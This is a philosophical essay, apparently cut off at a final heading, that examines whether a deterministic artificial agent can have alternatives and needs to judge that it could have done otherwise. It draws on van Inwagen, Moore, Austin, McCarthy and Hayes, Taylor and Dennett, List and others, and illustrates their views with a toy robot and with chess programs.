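# Free will in artificial agents: does a machine need to judge that it could have done otherwise?

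## What does it mean to say that an agent could have done otherwise?

Free will, as most philosophers use the term, is an agent's power to act otherwise than it does. People take that power for granted when they look back on what they did. Someone who misses a train thinks "I could have left earlier" and then "I should have left earlier". We can ask what makes such thoughts true, and whether a machine that picks its own actions would have any use for them. Philosophers have argued about free will in humans for centuries, but they have written very little about it in machines, as List (2024) points out in *Can AI systems have free will?*, even though there is plenty of work on whether AI systems could be moral agents or could feel anything.

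With a machine, at least, anyone can read the mechanism that produces a choice. In an informal essay on free will, Tomasik (2014) describes an imaginary robot, Willy, that can greet the experimenter, feed a bunny or break a cookie jar. Each day its program draws a weight between 0 and 1 for greetings, for bunny smiles and for smashing noises. It scores each action by multiplying each weight by the predicted amount of that thing the action would produce and adding the results, then takes the action with the highest score. On day 1 the weights are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and Willy greets the experimenter because greeting scores 0.95, against 0.6 for feeding the bunny and 0.45 for breaking the jar. On day 2 the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and Willy breaks the jar. The weights come from a pseudorandom generator, a procedure whose output looks random but follows entirely from a starting number, the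 seed.

It seems that Willy could have fed the bunny on day 2 instead of breaking the jar, since feeding was on the list and we may suppose that the bunny was there and the arm worked. But if we restart the same program with the same seed and the same sensor readings, Willy will break the jar every time.

### Determinism and the consequence argument

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of a system at one time, together with the laws or program that govern it, fixes every later state. Whether the universe is deterministic remains an open question. Some people think quantum physics has shown that it is not, but this is still in dispute, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003). Willy's program is deterministic by design, whether or not the universe is.

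Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Incompatibilism denies this. Incompatibilists disagree about whether determinism is true: hard determinists accept it and conclude that nobody has free will, while libertarians are sure that people have free will and conclude that determinism is false. Others think free will is impossible either way, and Willy's case illustrates why someone might. If the robot used radioactive decay instead of a pseudorandom generator, a rerun of day 2 might well end with the bunny fed, but the robot would have no more control over the decaying atoms than it had over the seed.

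The argument that most philosophers regard as the best one for incompatibilism is the consequence argument. Roughly, if determinism is true, what we do follows from the laws of nature and the distant past; neither of those is up to us; so what we do is not up to us. A careful early version comes from van Inwagen (1975), in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*. He imagines a judge who could stop an execution by raising his right hand at a time T. After calm deliberation, free of paralysis, drugs, hypnosis and pressure, the judge keeps his hand down and the prisoner dies. Let P₀ be a true description of the whole world at some moment before the judge's birth, P a true description of the world at T, and L all the laws of physics taken together. To be able to make a statement false is to have it in one's power to bring about something that would suffice for its falsity. Then:

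1. If determinism is true, P₀ and L together entail P.
2. Had the judge raised his hand at T, P would have been false.
3. So if he could have raised his hand, he could have made P false.
4. If he could have made P false, and P₀ with L entails P, he could have made the combination of P₀ and L false.
5. If he could have made that combination false, he could have made L false.
6. He could not have made L false.
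7. Therefore, if determinism is true, he could not have raised his hand.

The first two steps rest on definitions, and the third on what it means to be able to make a statement false. Step 4 is a matter of logic, since whatever falsifies P also falsifies anything that entails P. For step 5, van Inwagen combines the statement that the Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588 with the statement that he never visits Alaska. He can make the combined statement false only by going to Alaska, because he can't change what happened to the Armada, and the judge likewise can't make P₀ false. Step 6 depends on what a law is. Suppose nothing ever travels faster than light, but a physicist could build an accelerator that drives protons at twice that speed and never does. Then "nothing travels faster than light" is true but isn't a law, because nobody can perform an experiment that would falsify a law.

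All this also applies to Willy. P₀ becomes the state of the laboratory, the code and the seed just before someone switched the robot on, and L stays the same. The program should not replace L, because a program is weaker than a law. The experimenter can rewrite it, as she does on day 5 of Tomasik's story, so she could have made it false that the robot runs that code. But Willy could not have done so, and the question is about Willy's powers.

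In 1983 van Inwagen restated the argument using a rule he called Beta: if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about whether q is true if p is, then nobody has a choice about q. McKay and Johnson showed in 1996 that Beta implies a second rule, that if nobody has a choice about p and nobody has a choice about q, then nobody has a choice about p and q together. The second rule fails if, for example, nobody tosses a fair coin, though somebody could have. Nobody has a choice about the coin's not landing heads, because nobody can make it land heads, and the same is true of tails. But somebody did have a choice about its landing neither way, because they could have tossed it. Van Inwagen conceded the point in 2000 and offered a stronger reading of "no choice", on which nobody can do anything that might make p false, and the coin example does not refute the argument on that reading.

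David Lewis's deeper objection is that "could have made L false" has two readings. He granted that if the judge had raised his hand in a deterministic world, something else would have had to be different, and he thought the most likely difference was a tiny departure from the actual laws shortly before the decision. But the raised hand would not have caused that departure, which would have come first. If "could have made L false" means only that the judge could have done something such that L would then not have held, Lewis rejects step 6. If it means that the judge could have broken a law by his own act, or done something that caused a breach, Lewis rejects step 5, because being able to raise one's hand does not imply being able to do either. Incompatibilists deny that the judge had even the weaker ability. The dispute continues, and it depends largely on how one interprets counterfactuals,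 which are statements about what would have happened had something been different.

People often confuse this worry with a cruder one, that earlier causes force us to act as we do. Ismael, in *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism*, observes that under Newtonian laws later states fix earlier ones just as firmly as earlier states fix later ones, so nothing in the equations represents earlier states forcing later ones. That seems right, but it doesn't refute van Inwagen's argument, because his premises are about entailment rather than force.

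### Would have, had it chosen to

Compatibilists have also tried to remove the conflict by explaining what "could have" means. The philosopher G. E. Moore noted that he could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning, but could not have run two miles in five. He did neither, so some acts that a person doesn't do must be possible and others not. Moore suggested that "I could have" often means "I would have, if I had chosen to", which philosophers call the conditional analysis. Such a statement can be true even if determinism is true, because a different choice would have been a different cause and would have had a different effect. On this account, Willy could have fed the bunny on day 2, because the arm would have done it if the program had selected feeding. But Willy could not have flown to the bunny, whatever the program selected.

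The standard counterexample is a person who is unable to choose. In Keith Lehrer's version, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), someone is offered a bowl of small red sugar balls but has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. The conditional is true of him, since he would have taken one if he had chosen to. But he cannot bring himself to choose to, so most people would say that he could not have taken one.

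Willy ends up in something like this position. On day 5 the experimenter, tired of broken jars, adds a penalty of at least 10 times the expected scolding. By the estimates Willy used on day 1, breaking the jar can never earn more than 1.8, even with every weight at its maximum. So while she is in the room and a scolding is nearly certain, no draw of the weights can rank breaking the jar first. Willy's arm still works, and if the program had selected breaking the jar, the jar would have broken. The conditional analysis therefore implies that Willy could have broken it on day 20, but Lehrer's case gives reason to doubt this. Tomasik holds that the robot chooses to refrain during these weeks, and that view has some support, because Willy smashes the jar on day 50, when the experimenter is travelling to Germany and the expected scolding has fallen to 0.01. The man with the candy presumably would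 not touch it even in an empty room. A compatibilist can build on this difference by asking whether the choice would have changed if the reasons for it had changed, which is a more demanding test than Moore's.

Even a perfect analysis of this type would not refute the consequence argument, as van Inwagen explains. If his premises remain true when the compatibilist's conditional replaces every "could have", the argument still works. If one of them becomes false, he will say that the conditional does not mean the same as "could have", because he has given separate reasons for believing the original premise. A compatibilist who is unmoved by those reasons will keep the analysis and reject the premise. Such a compatibilist can use the conditional analysis to understand what ability might amount to in a deterministic world, but the analysis cannot convert anyone to compatibilism.

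### The missed putt

In *Ifs and Cans*, Austin (1956) argues that Moore misunderstood the "if" in "I can if I choose". "I pant if I run" states a condition and doesn't imply that I am panting, whereas "I can if I choose" does imply that I can. The "if" works like the one in "there are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them", where the biscuits are there whether or not you want them. Austin adds that "could have" is often the past tense of "can", and illustrates this with the Latin *potui*, "I was in a position to".

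Austin's best-known example, given in a footnote, is a golfer who misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. Austin insists that the golfer means he could have holed it in "conditions as they precisely were", not that he would have holed it if he had tried, since he did try, or if things had been a little different. Austin anticipates the objection that something must have caused the miss and so made success impossible. He answers that this belief belongs to modern science and conflicts with the older beliefs built into the word "can", according to which a human ability may fail now and then for no reason.

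Willy can fail at an act much as a golfer misses a putt. Suppose it selects feeding and reaches for a carrot, but the gripper slips. If the laboratory is deterministic, an exact replay produces the slip again, and "could have done it in those precise conditions" looks false. Yet if an engineer sets up fifty new attempts, each with the carrot at a slightly different angle, Willy may succeed in forty-eight. These two results fit the distinction between specific and general abilities. Someone has a general ability when training and constitution equip them for an act, whether or not they are in a position to perform it now. A trained tennis player miles from any court still has the general ability to serve. She has the specific ability when she stands at the line with racquet and ball and nothing is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that defenders of the conditional analysis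 could reply that the golfer had the general ability to sink such putts but lacked the specific ability on that occasion.

Austin would not have been satisfied, because his golfer is talking about that particular putt. Austin even says that further experiments may confirm that the golfer could have holed it that time. But further experiments would be other putts, which are evidence about a general ability. It is hard to see how they could bear on the one miss unless the golfer's claim was about putts very much like it. Read that way, the claim is sensible and compatible with determinism. It also resembles Romy Jaster's recent account, on which an agent has an ability if it succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which it intends to act, a proportion that an engineer can measure.

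The phrase "in exactly these circumstances", however, can be read in more than one way. Van Inwagen holds fixed the entire past and all the laws of nature, so only one act is possible in a deterministic world. List holds fixed only the facts one would mention in describing the agent as an agent and lets the finer physical detail vary, so several acts may remain possible. Ordinary English allows both readings. Calling an act an option, meaning an action the agent could take, is therefore not very informative until one specifies which facts are held fixed.

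### Can, could have, should have

Discussions of free will tend to conflate three judgments. An agent uses "I can feed the bunny" before choosing, to include feeding among its options. It uses "I could have fed the bunny" afterward, to include feeding among the options it had at the time. This second judgment contains no criticism, and one may say it with relief. "I should have fed the bunny" adds the verdict that feeding would have been better than what the agent did.

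The judgment that an agent should have done otherwise presupposes that it could have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who learn an act was never open to them generally think it irrational to go on regretting that they did not do it. The judgment also requires an estimate of what would have followed from the other act, and a standard for evaluating it. In the broken jar example from day 2, the experimenter shouts that Willy is a bad robot, but the program at that stage attaches no value to being shouted at, and by its own scoring the jar was the best choice available. "Willy should have left the jar alone" is therefore true by the experimenter's standard but false by the robot's. It is also ambiguous whether to judge the act by what the agent knew then or by what it has learned since.

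In counterfactual self-evaluation, an agent compares what it did with what would have happened if it had acted differently. Willy never does this. It lists its possible actions, scores them and acts. Its behavior improves on day 5 because somebody else reviewed it and rewrote the code.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought the forward-looking judgment should be built first. In *Free will and determinism* (McCarthy, 1984), an April 1984 letter to his colleague Don Perlis, he treats free will as a design problem and asks what a robot should believe about its own free will and that of other robots and people. He writes that a robot must apply the word "can" to itself in order to choose satisfactorily among alternatives. A robot may also improve by reviewing what it could have done, but McCarthy ranks this below working out which goals are within its reach at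 the moment. He suspected that philosophers dwell on "could have" because they care about praise and blame, and he thought one could work on "can" without addressing either.

The ranking is a designer's judgment, and McCarthy offers no experiment to support it. He also didn't think "can" was easy. He recalls his young daughter answering a question about whether she could do something with "I can, but I won't", and remarks that robots were a long way from such sophistication. Willy still is, because its program drops the lower-scoring actions without recording that they were possible. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist best known for his work on causal reasoning, emphasizes the other end of the ranking. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he predicts that the first evidence of free will in robots will be their telling one another "You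 should have done better".

McCarthy and Pearl need not contradict each other, because they may have different tasks in mind. A functional requirement is a capacity without which an agent of a given kind cannot do a given task, or cannot do it as well. So the claim that machines require counterfactual self-evaluation is really four claims, and each could be true while the others are false:

- An agent needs it in order to choose. Willy already tells against the strict version, since it chooses without ever looking back, but an agent that looked back might choose better.
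- An agent needs it in order to learn from what it has done. McCarthy allowed that it helps, which is less than saying that nothing else would do.
- Agents need it in order to coordinate with one another, as Pearl's remark suggests.
- An agent needs it in order to be responsible for what it does. This claim is separate from the older one that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, which Harry Frankfurt challenged in 1969.

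## How can a deterministic program have alternatives?

All four claims assume that the agent had another act available, and a program that does the same thing on every rerun seems to have none. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, treated this as a practical problem for programmers. They argued that an intelligent program needs an exact sense of "can" that gives it several alternatives "without denying that it is a deterministic machine".

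### Cutting the output lines

McCarthy and Hayes picture the world as a set of simple machines called finite automata, which send signals to one another. At each tick of a clock, an automaton's state and the signals it receives determine its next state, and its state determines the signals it sends. To find out what one automaton can do, we disconnect its output lines from the rest of the system and choose for ourselves the signals that the system receives in their place. The automaton "can" bring about a condition if some sequence of these signals would eventually make the condition true, whether or not its own rules would make it send that sequence.

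In *Free Will - Even for Robots*, McCarthy (2000) works through an example with three automata, all of which start in state 0:

- Automaton 1 sends automaton 2 the signal 2 while its own state is 0, and the signal 1 after that. Its state goes up by 1 at each step, because automaton 2 always sends it a 1.
- Automaton 2 adds to its state whatever automaton 1 sends, plus twice whatever automaton 3 sends.
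- Automaton 3 stays in state 0 if it starts there, and sends 0 as long as it does.

The state of automaton 2 changes according to a₂(t+1) = a₂(t) + s₁(t) + 2s₃(t), where a₂ is its state and s₁ and s₃ are the signals from automata 1 and 3. When nobody interferes, automaton 1 sends 2 at time 0 and automaton 3 sends 0, so automaton 2 moves from state 0 to 0 + 2 + 0 = 2. Its state then increases to 3, 4, 5 and so on. Since none of the signals is negative, its state never decreases, so it will never be in state 1.

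If we cut the line out of automaton 1 and put a 1 on it at time 0, automaton 2 moves to 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. So automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1, but it won't, because its rule makes it send a 2. If we cut the line out of automaton 3 instead, automaton 1 still sends its 2, and automaton 2 moves to 2 if the cut line carries a 0 and to 4 if it carries a 1. Either way automaton 2 is past state 1 and can't return, so automaton 3 can't put it there. Automaton 2 can't put itself there either, because its output affects only automaton 1, and too late to change the first signal.

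It was certain from the start that neither automaton 1 nor automaton 3 would put automaton 2 in state 1. The definition still distinguishes automaton 1 from automaton 3 by arithmetic that anyone can check.

On this definition, what an automaton can do depends on its place in the system, not on what is inside it, so any other machine wired into the same place could do the same things. McCarthy thought this captured something that people care about. He remarked that East Germany denied its citizens choices, but not the kind of free will that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics.

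The definition needs more work if signals also arrive from outside the system. Suppose a robot stands at a keypad that opens a door, and the code changes daily. Each day some sequence of key presses opens the door, so in one sense the robot can open it. But if the robot has no way to learn the code, we would usually say that it can't. McCarthy and Hayes define both senses. In the first, the automaton's outputs may depend on everything the system has received, including signals the automaton has no access to, while in the second they may depend only on what the automaton itself receives. In 1969 they did not know which was preferable, and by 2000 McCarthy thought both were likely to be useful.

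### Where should the cut go?

This definition is close to the conditional analysis, with "if it had sent other signals" in place of "if it had chosen to", and it has the same weakness. If we draw the line between Willy's program and its arm, Willy counts as able to break the jar on day 20, even though the penalty means no draw of the weights would have led it to do so.

We might move the cut, as McCarthy and Hayes do with a person. If we cut at the joints, we can ask whether he could fit through a hole, but we also have to say that he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we cut where nerve signals reach the muscles, he can no longer jump over the building, because his muscles are not strong enough. But he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned to, since the right nerve signals would keep him upright. McCarthy and Hayes then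 imagine an "organ of will" that makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain, which holds his knowledge. If we cut between the two, he cannot dial the President's secret telephone number, because he does not know it. Even this cut does not explain why someone says "I cannot go without saying goodbye" because a child would be hurt.

McCarthy and Hayes accept that what a person can do depends on where we cut. They deny that this is a defect, though it invites the obvious objection that there is then no fact about what the person can do. If we keep narrowing the notion of "can", we reach one on which people can do only what they actually do, which is superfluous because "does" already covers it. The wider notions all have uses, and a single sentence sometimes draws on two of them. I think this is right as far as it goes, but it means "Willy could have broken the jar" is incomplete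 until someone names the cut. An engineer asking whether the arm is strong enough and an experimenter asking whether the penalty works need different cuts and will get different answers.

A more radical version of the objection concerns how we divide the world into automata. McCarthy and Hayes imagine two Martians watching a meeting. One sees several people interacting. The other treats all the heads as one automaton and all the bodies as another, and so reaches different conclusions about what can do what. The first Martian can answer that each head interacts much more closely with its own body than with the other heads, and that when the meeting ends, the heads will stop interacting with each other but not with their bodies.

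They support this with a counting argument. Any automaton with k states can be rewritten as a pair of automata with m and n states, provided that m times n is at least k. But only a few automata can be split so that few distinct signals pass between the two parts. A system that has one such split is very unlikely to have a second that is really different. They conclude that our customary division of the world into people and things is almost certainly unique and objective.

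I don't think the argument shows that much. It is about what is typical among all possible automata, and neither organisms nor computer programs are typical. Both are built from parts within parts, with narrow channels at many levels, which is why McCarthy and Hayes could find several sensible places to cut a single person. The argument gives good reason to treat Willy and the bunny as separate things, but much less reason to cut at Willy's arm rather than where the program compares its scores.

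### Result and Choose

A stone wired into the place of automaton 1 would have the same abilities by this definition, although it chooses nothing. McCarthy therefore distinguished having choices from knowing about them, and in 2000 he gave a minimal logic for "I can, but I won't". If an action is possible, the agent can reach the situation that would result from it. The agent should take the action if that situation is better than every other one it can reach, and will not take it if some other reachable situation is better. A robot with these rules could conclude both that it can break the jar and that it won't.

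McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, which he went on revising until 2005, reduces the idea further. An agent has simple deterministic free will if it works out the consequences of alternative actions and then takes the one whose consequences it prefers. He writes Result(a, s) for the situation that would follow if the agent did action a in situation s. A theory of Result is nondeterministic, because it tells us where each action would lead without telling us which action will occur. A second formula supplies that:

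Choose(actor, a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the actor prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and otherwise a₂.

The last step asserts that the actor does whatever Choose returns. This makes the whole theory deterministic, although one part of it describes two futures.

McCarthy gives the example of greedy John, who prefers any situation in which he has more money. In situation S₀, action A₁ would leave John with $2 million and action A₂ would leave him with $1 million, so the theory implies that he does A₁. The theory still contains the true statement that A₂ would have left him with $1 million, and John could not have reached his decision without it. This does not contradict his doing A₁, because Result(A₂, S₀), the result of doing A₂ in S₀, is an approximate situation in John's own model, not a complete state of the universe that the laws of nature rule out. McCarthy adds that deciding what sort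 of thing such a situation should be is part of the problem of building human-level AI.

Willy passes this test, and so does an ordinary chess program, which generates the legal moves, looks ahead from each and plays the best one. In the 2000 paper, McCarthy says that an automobile has no free will, a chess program has a minimal amount and a human has a lot. He thought a chess program could have more if it compared the consequences of its moves in detail and not just their scores, or if it could treat its set of moves as an object. Human players do this when they call a position "cramped", meaning that it offers few moves that aren't disastrous.

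Reflexes, such as blinking when something flies at the eye, fail the test because the animal isn't comparing futures. An animal that weighed the danger to its eyes before pushing through a bush would pass. McCarthy also notes that practice often replaces comparison with an automatic response. By this test, oddly, a skilled driver who brakes without thinking exercises less free will than a learner who has to think about it. That may be acceptable in a theory of how agents choose, but it would be a poor guide to whom we should blame, a question McCarthy again leaves aside.

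For McCarthy, whether a program has free will depends on its structure, so two programs can behave identically although only one of them has it. Tic-tac-toe has so few positions that a programmer can store the right move for each one in a table, and the computer scientist Ken Thompson built such tables for chess endings with five or fewer pieces. A program that looks up its move in the table will play exactly like one that searches, but it considers no alternatives, so McCarthy says it lacks simple free will.

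The difference between the two programs matters when the rules change, even though nobody playing against them under the original rules could tell them apart. If we change the rules so that three in a row loses, the searching program will play well as soon as we update which results count as wins. The table is useless until someone recomputes it. That recomputation will itself involve comparing moves, so the table still depends on a comparison, made earlier by another program.

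McCarthy used the same idea to propose a test for apes. An ape moves a lever left or right to push a prize off a shelf, and six baffles deflect the prize toward the ape or toward a rival. The baffles have 64 possible settings. If the ape learns on 32 of them and then succeeds on the other 32 without further trial and error, it is reasonable to think that it can predict the bounces mentally, since a memorized table would have no entries for the new settings. The test is not conclusive, because the ape might use a shortcut, such as counting how many baffles point left. But it shows how an agent's behavior in new cases can be evidence about its internal structure.

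McCarthy conjectured that any successful program for the full game of chess must have at least simple free will, because a lookup table of moves would be far too large. No one has built such a table, but chess engines based on neural networks can now play well with look-ahead switched off, by playing the move the network rates highest after a single pass. Whether these engines have simple free will depends on whether anything in that pass amounts to comparing consequences, which is hard to tell from the outside.

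### Could the program have castled?

McCarthy's theory explains how an agent uses alternatives before it acts, but not whether a rejected alternative was really possible. *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (Taylor and Dennett, 2010) addresses that question. As a simplification, it defines a possible world as a function that assigns 1 to every point of space and time that matter occupies and 0 to every other point. On this account, something could have happened if it does happen in at least one world in some set X. The argument about "could have" is then about which worlds to include in X.

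Austin's missed putt shows how X can be too large. If X includes worlds in which a hopeless golfer took years of lessons, then he could have holed the putt, but not in the sense anyone meant. X should therefore contain only worlds much like ours. However, Taylor and Dennett see no good reason to shrink it to worlds identical to ours in the moments before the putt. *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2010) points out that Austin's own appeal to further experiments already requires the broader X.

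Their main illustration is a pair of chess programs that play each other repeatedly on one computer. The programs use a pseudorandom generator for some of their choices, so the games differ, but the same series of games recurs after every reboot, as in the passage quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* Suppose that in one game castling was legal, but the program made another move. Could it have castled?

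Suppose a chess program failed to castle, and we generate a thousand very similar cases, with a pawn on a different square or the program's random number generator at a different point in its sequence. The program castles in 300 of them. Its opponent, another program, castles in none because its programmer forgot to write the code for castling. By Taylor and Dennett's standard, the first program could have castled and its opponent could not. If we consider only cases with exactly the same computer state, neither could have castled, and we lose a distinction that matters to anyone who wants to repair the opponent or beat the first program.

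It is less clear how to choose the thousand positions. Perhaps the program castles when a certain pawn is one square further on, but never castles in the actual position, whatever digits the generator supplies. Then it could have castled if we vary the pawns, but not if we vary only the digits. The same problem arises with Willy on day 20. Willy never breaks the jar if we vary only the seed and leave the experimenter in the room, but sometimes does if we also vary whether she is there. Taylor and Dennett admit that their notion of similarity is vague, and they think the vagueness belongs to counterfactual thinking itself. I agree, but as with McCarthy's cuts, this means two people may both be right when one says Willy could have broken the jar and the other says it couldn't.

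### Possibility at different levels

List also lets some details vary, but he has a principle for deciding which. We can describe an AI system at a micro-level, as an enormous number of binary operations in logic gates, or at a macro-level, as an agent that has beliefs and goals and acts. Something is possible at a given level if the state at that level leaves it open. Many different micro-states can underlie the same macro-state, so the macro-state may leave more than one action open even though each micro-state determines a single action.

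A system with four fine-grained states is enough to show this. Call the states a₁, a₂, b and c, and suppose that from the macro-level a₁ and a₂ look the same, so that both count as the coarse state A:

| Fine state now | Fine state next | Coarse state now | Coarse state next |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | b | A | B |
| a₂ | c | A | C |
| b | b | B | B |
| c | c | C | C |

Every fine state has exactly one successor, so the system is deterministic at the fine level. At the coarse level, A can lead to B or to C. B can never lead to C, so some transitions are still impossible. We could read A as "Willy is facing the bunny and the jar", B as "Willy feeds the bunny" and C as "Willy breaks the jar". Then a₁ and a₂ would differ only in a digit inside the pseudorandom generator.

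A coarse description can produce alternatives merely by leaving out the past. If we change the example so that the fine states cycle from a₁ to b to a₂ to c and back to a₁, the coarse states repeat the sequence A, B, A, C. A still leads sometimes to B and sometimes to C, but the previous coarse state determines which, because an A that follows a B always leads to C. If the system can remember what it did last, that memory belongs in the agent-level description, and adding it removes the alternatives.

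Preferences cause a similar difficulty. The digits in Willy's generator affect its choice only by setting the day's weights, which are the nearest thing Willy has to desires. If we include the weights in the agent-level state, as we would include a person's desires, only one action can follow. List describes a similar case in which he dislikes alcohol and always orders something else. His friends can predict his order, yet he says he makes a real choice and could choose otherwise. His simplified picture of coarse and fine states does not by itself show that he could, because his dislike of alcohol is a fact about him as an agent.

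List's account of explanation supports the claim that a deterministic program can have alternatives. When we explain someone's behavior by their beliefs and goals, we assume that they had several options, evaluated them in light of those goals, and picked one on that basis. The options must exist before preferences can select among them. McCarthy makes the same division between options and selection with Result and Choose. For agents with settled preferences, I think List's argument depends more on this division than on the difference between levels.

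List and McCarthy nonetheless disagree about chess programs. List thinks it would be counterintuitive to give a simple chess computer free will, since we can explain it just as well without mentioning choice, by a rule that takes each position to the next. That rule is in effect McCarthy's lookup table. Nobody can write the table down for the full game, and the only practical way to state the rule is to say that the program plays the move that scores best. List concedes in a footnote that someone might argue such a rule has not really eliminated choice. He also allows that a system may qualify if it is too complex to explain in practice without mentioning goals. By that standard, a strong chess program looks like a better candidate than he suggests, though a thermostat does not.

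### Are these alternatives real?

An incompatibilist will say that none of this gives a program real alternatives. The computer's complete state determines its next move, and other moves seem possible only because we don't know that state or have decided to ignore it. McCarthy's remarks about chess seem to support this. He writes that superhuman Martians could compute a chess program's move from its initial electronic state. Someone with less computing power could find the move by running the same program on another machine. A human opponent may rule out the obviously disastrous moves and still not know which of two others the program will play. Both moves are possible in the opponent's model, but the Martians know which one the program will play.

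The charge of ignorance is easier to answer. McCarthy's opponent is ignorant, but the automaton definition of "can" does not depend on anyone's ignorance. In the three-automaton example, we knew every state and rule, and automaton 1 could still put automaton 2 in state 1, while automaton 3 could not. The Martians would get the same answer. They would also agree that state A in the table can lead to B or C, even if they knew the system was in a₁.

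The incompatibilist can reply that the system is actually in a₁, and that from a₁ it can only go to b. A describes a kind of situation, and we wanted to know about this particular one. John Martin Fischer, a philosopher who believes that moral responsibility is compatible with determinism, makes a version of this argument against Dennett. Fischer (2003) agrees that there are many notions of possibility and that scientists often need the broad ones, partly because they don't know the details of the past. But he says that when we think we are free to take any of several paths, we picture each path branching off from the one actual past, under the actual laws. A benefit on some path matters to my decision only if I can "get there from here". If determinism is true, only one path meets that condition.

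Dennett asks why anyone should want possibility in this narrow sense. He argues that serious investigators never use it, because knowing whether the same thing would happen again in exactly the same circumstances would not satisfy their curiosity. Fischer answers that the narrow sense is natural and very old, and that compatibilists make no progress by dismissing it. Ackermans (2017) reports in *Compatibilism and the Basic Argument* that when Fischer later stated it as a formal principle, Dennett called the requirement to hold the entire actual past fixed "unmotivated". By then they were mostly arguing about who had the burden of proof.

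I think Dennett has the stronger argument, for a reason that Philosophical Disquisitions gives in a footnote. If two futures could follow from exactly the same past, the agent's character, beliefs and reasoning would be the same in both, so the difference between them would have to come from something that has no bearing on whether the agent is responsible. This doesn't refute Fischer, who claims only that people want such freedom and that determinism would take it away. But it makes it harder to see what Willy would gain from a radioactive source.

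As a compromise, Ackermans suggests that when we hold the past fixed in deciding, we hold fixed only what we *know* of it, which is always consistent with more than one possible world. An action is then within my power only if it is consistent with what I know and doing it would not force me to give up anything I knew before. Our choices meet this condition even if determinism is true. Ackermans offers it only as a necessary condition for ability, since a man who doesn't know that the door is locked may find leaving consistent with everything he knows and still be unable to leave. But the condition does make my options depend on my ignorance, and an incompatibilist will say that this was the original objection.

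Jerry Fodor makes a blunter objection in *Why would Mother Nature bother?*, published in the London Review of Books. Dennett had allowed that his view might differ only in terminology from that of a hard determinist who believes in "something rather like free will". Fodor replies that, in that case, what Dennett calls free is just what Fodor calls determined, which is little comfort. That is a fair complaint about comfort, but a hard determinist who writes chess programs still needs a word for the difference between a program that didn't castle and one that has no code for castling.

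The narrow sense of "can" would also be useless to the program. To list only the moves its exact state left open, the program would first have to compute which move it was going to make, and it needs the list to compute that.

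## Why must an agent treat its own choice as open while it deliberates?

A program that compares moves has to treat several of them as available, although it will make only one. People must do the same, since someone who is already certain that she will take the left-hand path has nothing to deliberate about. All sides in the free will debate accept that rational deliberation presupposes some belief in freedom, according to *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*, but they disagree about what that belief is. If it is the belief that nothing yet determines the choice, a robot that knew it was deterministic would hold contradictory beliefs every time it made a decision.

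### The fork and the two doors

Van Inwagen (2009), in *Metaphysics*, compares someone making a decision to a traveler hesitating between forks in a road. In 1983, he argued that anyone who deliberates about whether to do A or B shows by her behavior that she believes she can do A and believes she can do B. He therefore concluded that rejecting free will means "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency".

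Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, offers a weaker reading of what the deliberator believes. A hiker at a fork says that he can take either path, depending on which he chooses, and that he hasn't made up his mind. He isn't aware of anything that will cause him to choose one of them, and as far as he can tell the choice is up to him. Kapitan takes the hiker to presume both that he would take a given path if and only if he chose to, and that nothing he believes settles whether he will.

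The first presumption alone is too weak. Nadia walks into an ice cream shop believing that she would eat chocolate if she chose to. But she dislikes the taste, knows that chocolate gives her a rash, and believes that these facts will cause her not to choose it, so chocolate is not an open alternative for her. She resembles the man who cannot bring himself to take a red sugar ball, but Kapitan is asking what she believes about her options, not what she is able to do.

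Neither presumption rules out determinism. Kapitan thinks the opposite view appeals to people partly because they confuse not believing that their choice is determined with believing that it is not determined. The hiker has no belief that prior causes will send him left, but it doesn't follow that he believes there are no such causes. He can even believe that prior causes determine which path he will take, as long as he has no belief about which one they determine.

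Van Inwagen has a good reply. He imagines a man in a room with two doors who believes that one is unlocked and the other locked and impassable, but has no idea which is which. The man doesn't know which door he will leave by, yet he seems unable to deliberate about which one to leave by. The philosopher Dana Nelkin remarks that he can deliberate about which handle to jiggle, but not about which door to open. A determinist believes that all but one of her options are closed and doesn't know which one is open, so she seems always to be in the same position as this man.

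*On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* (Caruso 2020) adopts the philosopher Derk Pereboom's two conditions for rational deliberation. First, for each act she is considering, the agent must not be certain that she will do it or that she won't, and she must not believe that it conflicts with what she already treats as settled. Second, she must believe that if she judged one of the acts best, she would normally do it for that reason. The man in the room fails the second condition, because he believes that one of the doors would stay shut whatever he decided. A determinist choosing a shirt meets it, because she believes that if she judged the blue one best, she would put it on. Without the code, the robot at the keypad can deliberate about which keys to press, but not about whether to open the door.

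*Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) objects that this leaves no relevant difference between the case where deliberating is irrational and the case where it is supposed to be rational. But there does seem to be a difference. The man's door stays locked whatever he decides, whereas the determinist leaves the blue shirt in the drawer only because she prefers another, so the causes of her choice work through her judgment.

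Caruso also argues more bluntly that he deliberated one morning about what to wear while believing that prior causes determined his choice, so it must be possible to do both. His opponents can say that he deliberated irrationally, but they need an argument for that, and the two-door case was their best one. A programmer could run a similar test by adding the sentence "this program is deterministic" to Willy's data. None of the scores would change, because the sentence contains no information about which action will be chosen.

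In a passage that The Information Philosopher quotes, Nelkin says humans have a sense of freedom because they are rational deliberators, whereas they are subject to perceptual illusions because of their physiology. If she is right, a robot that weighed reasons would also have something like this sense of freedom, whatever its hardware.

### Can an agent predict its own choice while making it?

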